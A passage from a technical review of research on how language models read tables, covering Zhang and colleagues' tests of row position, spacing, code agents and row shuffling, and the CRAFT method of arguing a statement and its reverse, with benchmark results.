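| GPT-5 Mini, direct | 43.9 | 52.8 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 16.7 (8.1 to 26.9) |
| GPT-5 Mini, code | 68.9 | 73.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 3.3 (−3.5 to 10.3) |

With direct reading, all three models did clearly better when the critical rows were at the bottom. With code, the differences were smaller and all three intervals include zero. This does not prove that code removes the position effect, because the intervals also include differences of 10 points or more. All three code agents scored lowest when the critical rows were at the top, although MiniMax scored equally low when they were in the second position. Zhang and colleagues also do not report testing whether the position effect differs between the two modes.

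They do report such a test for spacing, and it gives stronger evidence that the code agents are less sensitive to layout. When the critical rows were further apart, the rate at which direct reading found all of them fell by 16.2 points for Qwen Plus, 9.6 for MiniMax and 7.9 for GPT-5 Mini. The rate for the code agents fell by only 2 to 4 points. The difference between the two modes was statistically clear for Qwen Plus and GPT-5 Mini, but not for MiniMax.

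Code may help because a program can check every row for errors such as empty cells, wherever the row is. However, the code agents had up to five responses instead of one, so some of the improvement could come from the extra attempts. MiniMax was worse at finding errors with code, partly because 207 of its 900 submissions in the position test were invalid, compared with 8 in direct mode.

The experiment measures whether a model finds the faulty rows, not whether it answers the question correctly. In a separate test of 154 questions, Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers on the original tables, on tables with the errors marked, and on tables that people had already repaired:

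| Model | Direct: original | Marked | Repaired | Code: original | Marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 16.2 | 18.8 | 29.2 | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 35.7 | 31.8 | 67.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 18.8 | 22.7 | 37.0 | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

On repaired tables, the code agents answered 93% to 98% of the questions correctly, far more than the same models did by reading the tables without code. Choosing columns and writing code therefore caused few errors in this test. The main difficulty was deciding how to handle faulty values, since accuracy stayed below 60% even when the models had the locations of the errors.

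### Reading the table in several orders

A model finds different errors when the rows are in a different order, so Zhang and colleagues had models inspect each table five times and combined the rows they reported. Qwen Plus's combined list contained all the critical rows for 58.9% of the tables when the order stayed the same, and for 78.7% when the rows were randomly reordered each time. Reordering improved MiniMax's result by 19.9 points and GLM-4.5-Air's by 5.7, though the latter gain could be due to chance. Both versions used five requests, so repetition alone does not explain the gains.

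The effect on the final answers was smaller. A code agent based on Qwen Plus answered 64.9% of 313 questions correctly when it received the errors found in shuffled tables, and 60.7% when it received those found in tables with the original row order. The confidence interval for this difference runs from −0.3 to 9.0 points. Shuffling the rows clearly helped Qwen Plus find errors, but it is less certain that this improved the answers.

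### CRAFT: arguing a statement and its reverse

A model that reads a table correctly can still discard evidence it needs by selecting too few rows. In an example from *CRAFT* (June 2026), a model had to check the statement that, after 2000, only Brazil and England contributed one player to the Utah Jazz, a basketball team. It kept only the rows for Brazil and England, found one player from each and judged the statement true. The full table also lists Carlos Arroyo from Puerto Rico, who played for the team from 2002 to 2005.

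CRAFT also has the model argue the reverse, in this case that Brazil and England were not the only ones to contribute a player. This led the model to keep the row for Puerto Rico, and it correctly rejected the original statement. For an ordinary question, the model first turns a possible answer into a statement.

To find a useful reverse, the model writes several candidates, each with a short SQL query that could check it. CRAFT chooses the candidate whose query has the most operations that the original doesn't need. It uses the queries only for this comparison. If the two arguments lead to different answers, the model rates how well the evidence supports each answer. If the ratings are close, it also tests each answer against the evidence for the other.

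Besides the gains on WikiTableQuestions reported earlier, CRAFT also made large gains on TAT-QA. With Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 71.8% on TAT-QA, compared with 61.6% for Table-Critic, the strongest earlier method in that test. With Qwen2.5-72B, the scores were 73.9% and 65.7%. However, even the cheapest version of the full CRAFT method used about 1.8 times as many tokens as Table-Critic on WikiTableQuestions, after weighting for the higher price of output tokens.

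CRAFT often reached a correct final answer after a wrong first guess. With a Llama 3 model on WikiTableQuestions, the possible answer in the first statement was right for 61.5% of questions and the final answer for 81.3%. CRAFT corrected 59.3% of the wrong guesses. This figure overstates how often it recovered from a real mistake, because the model may fill in a random value of the right type when it cannot find an answer at first.

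*CRAFT* measures only accuracy and reports no tests with reordered rows or columns, deleted cells or changed values, so it is unknown whether the method reduces reliance on shortcuts. The reverse statement could lead a model to use values it would otherwise overlook. But the same model processes the same linearised table for both arguments, so a bias toward the leftmost year or a memorised fact could influence both.
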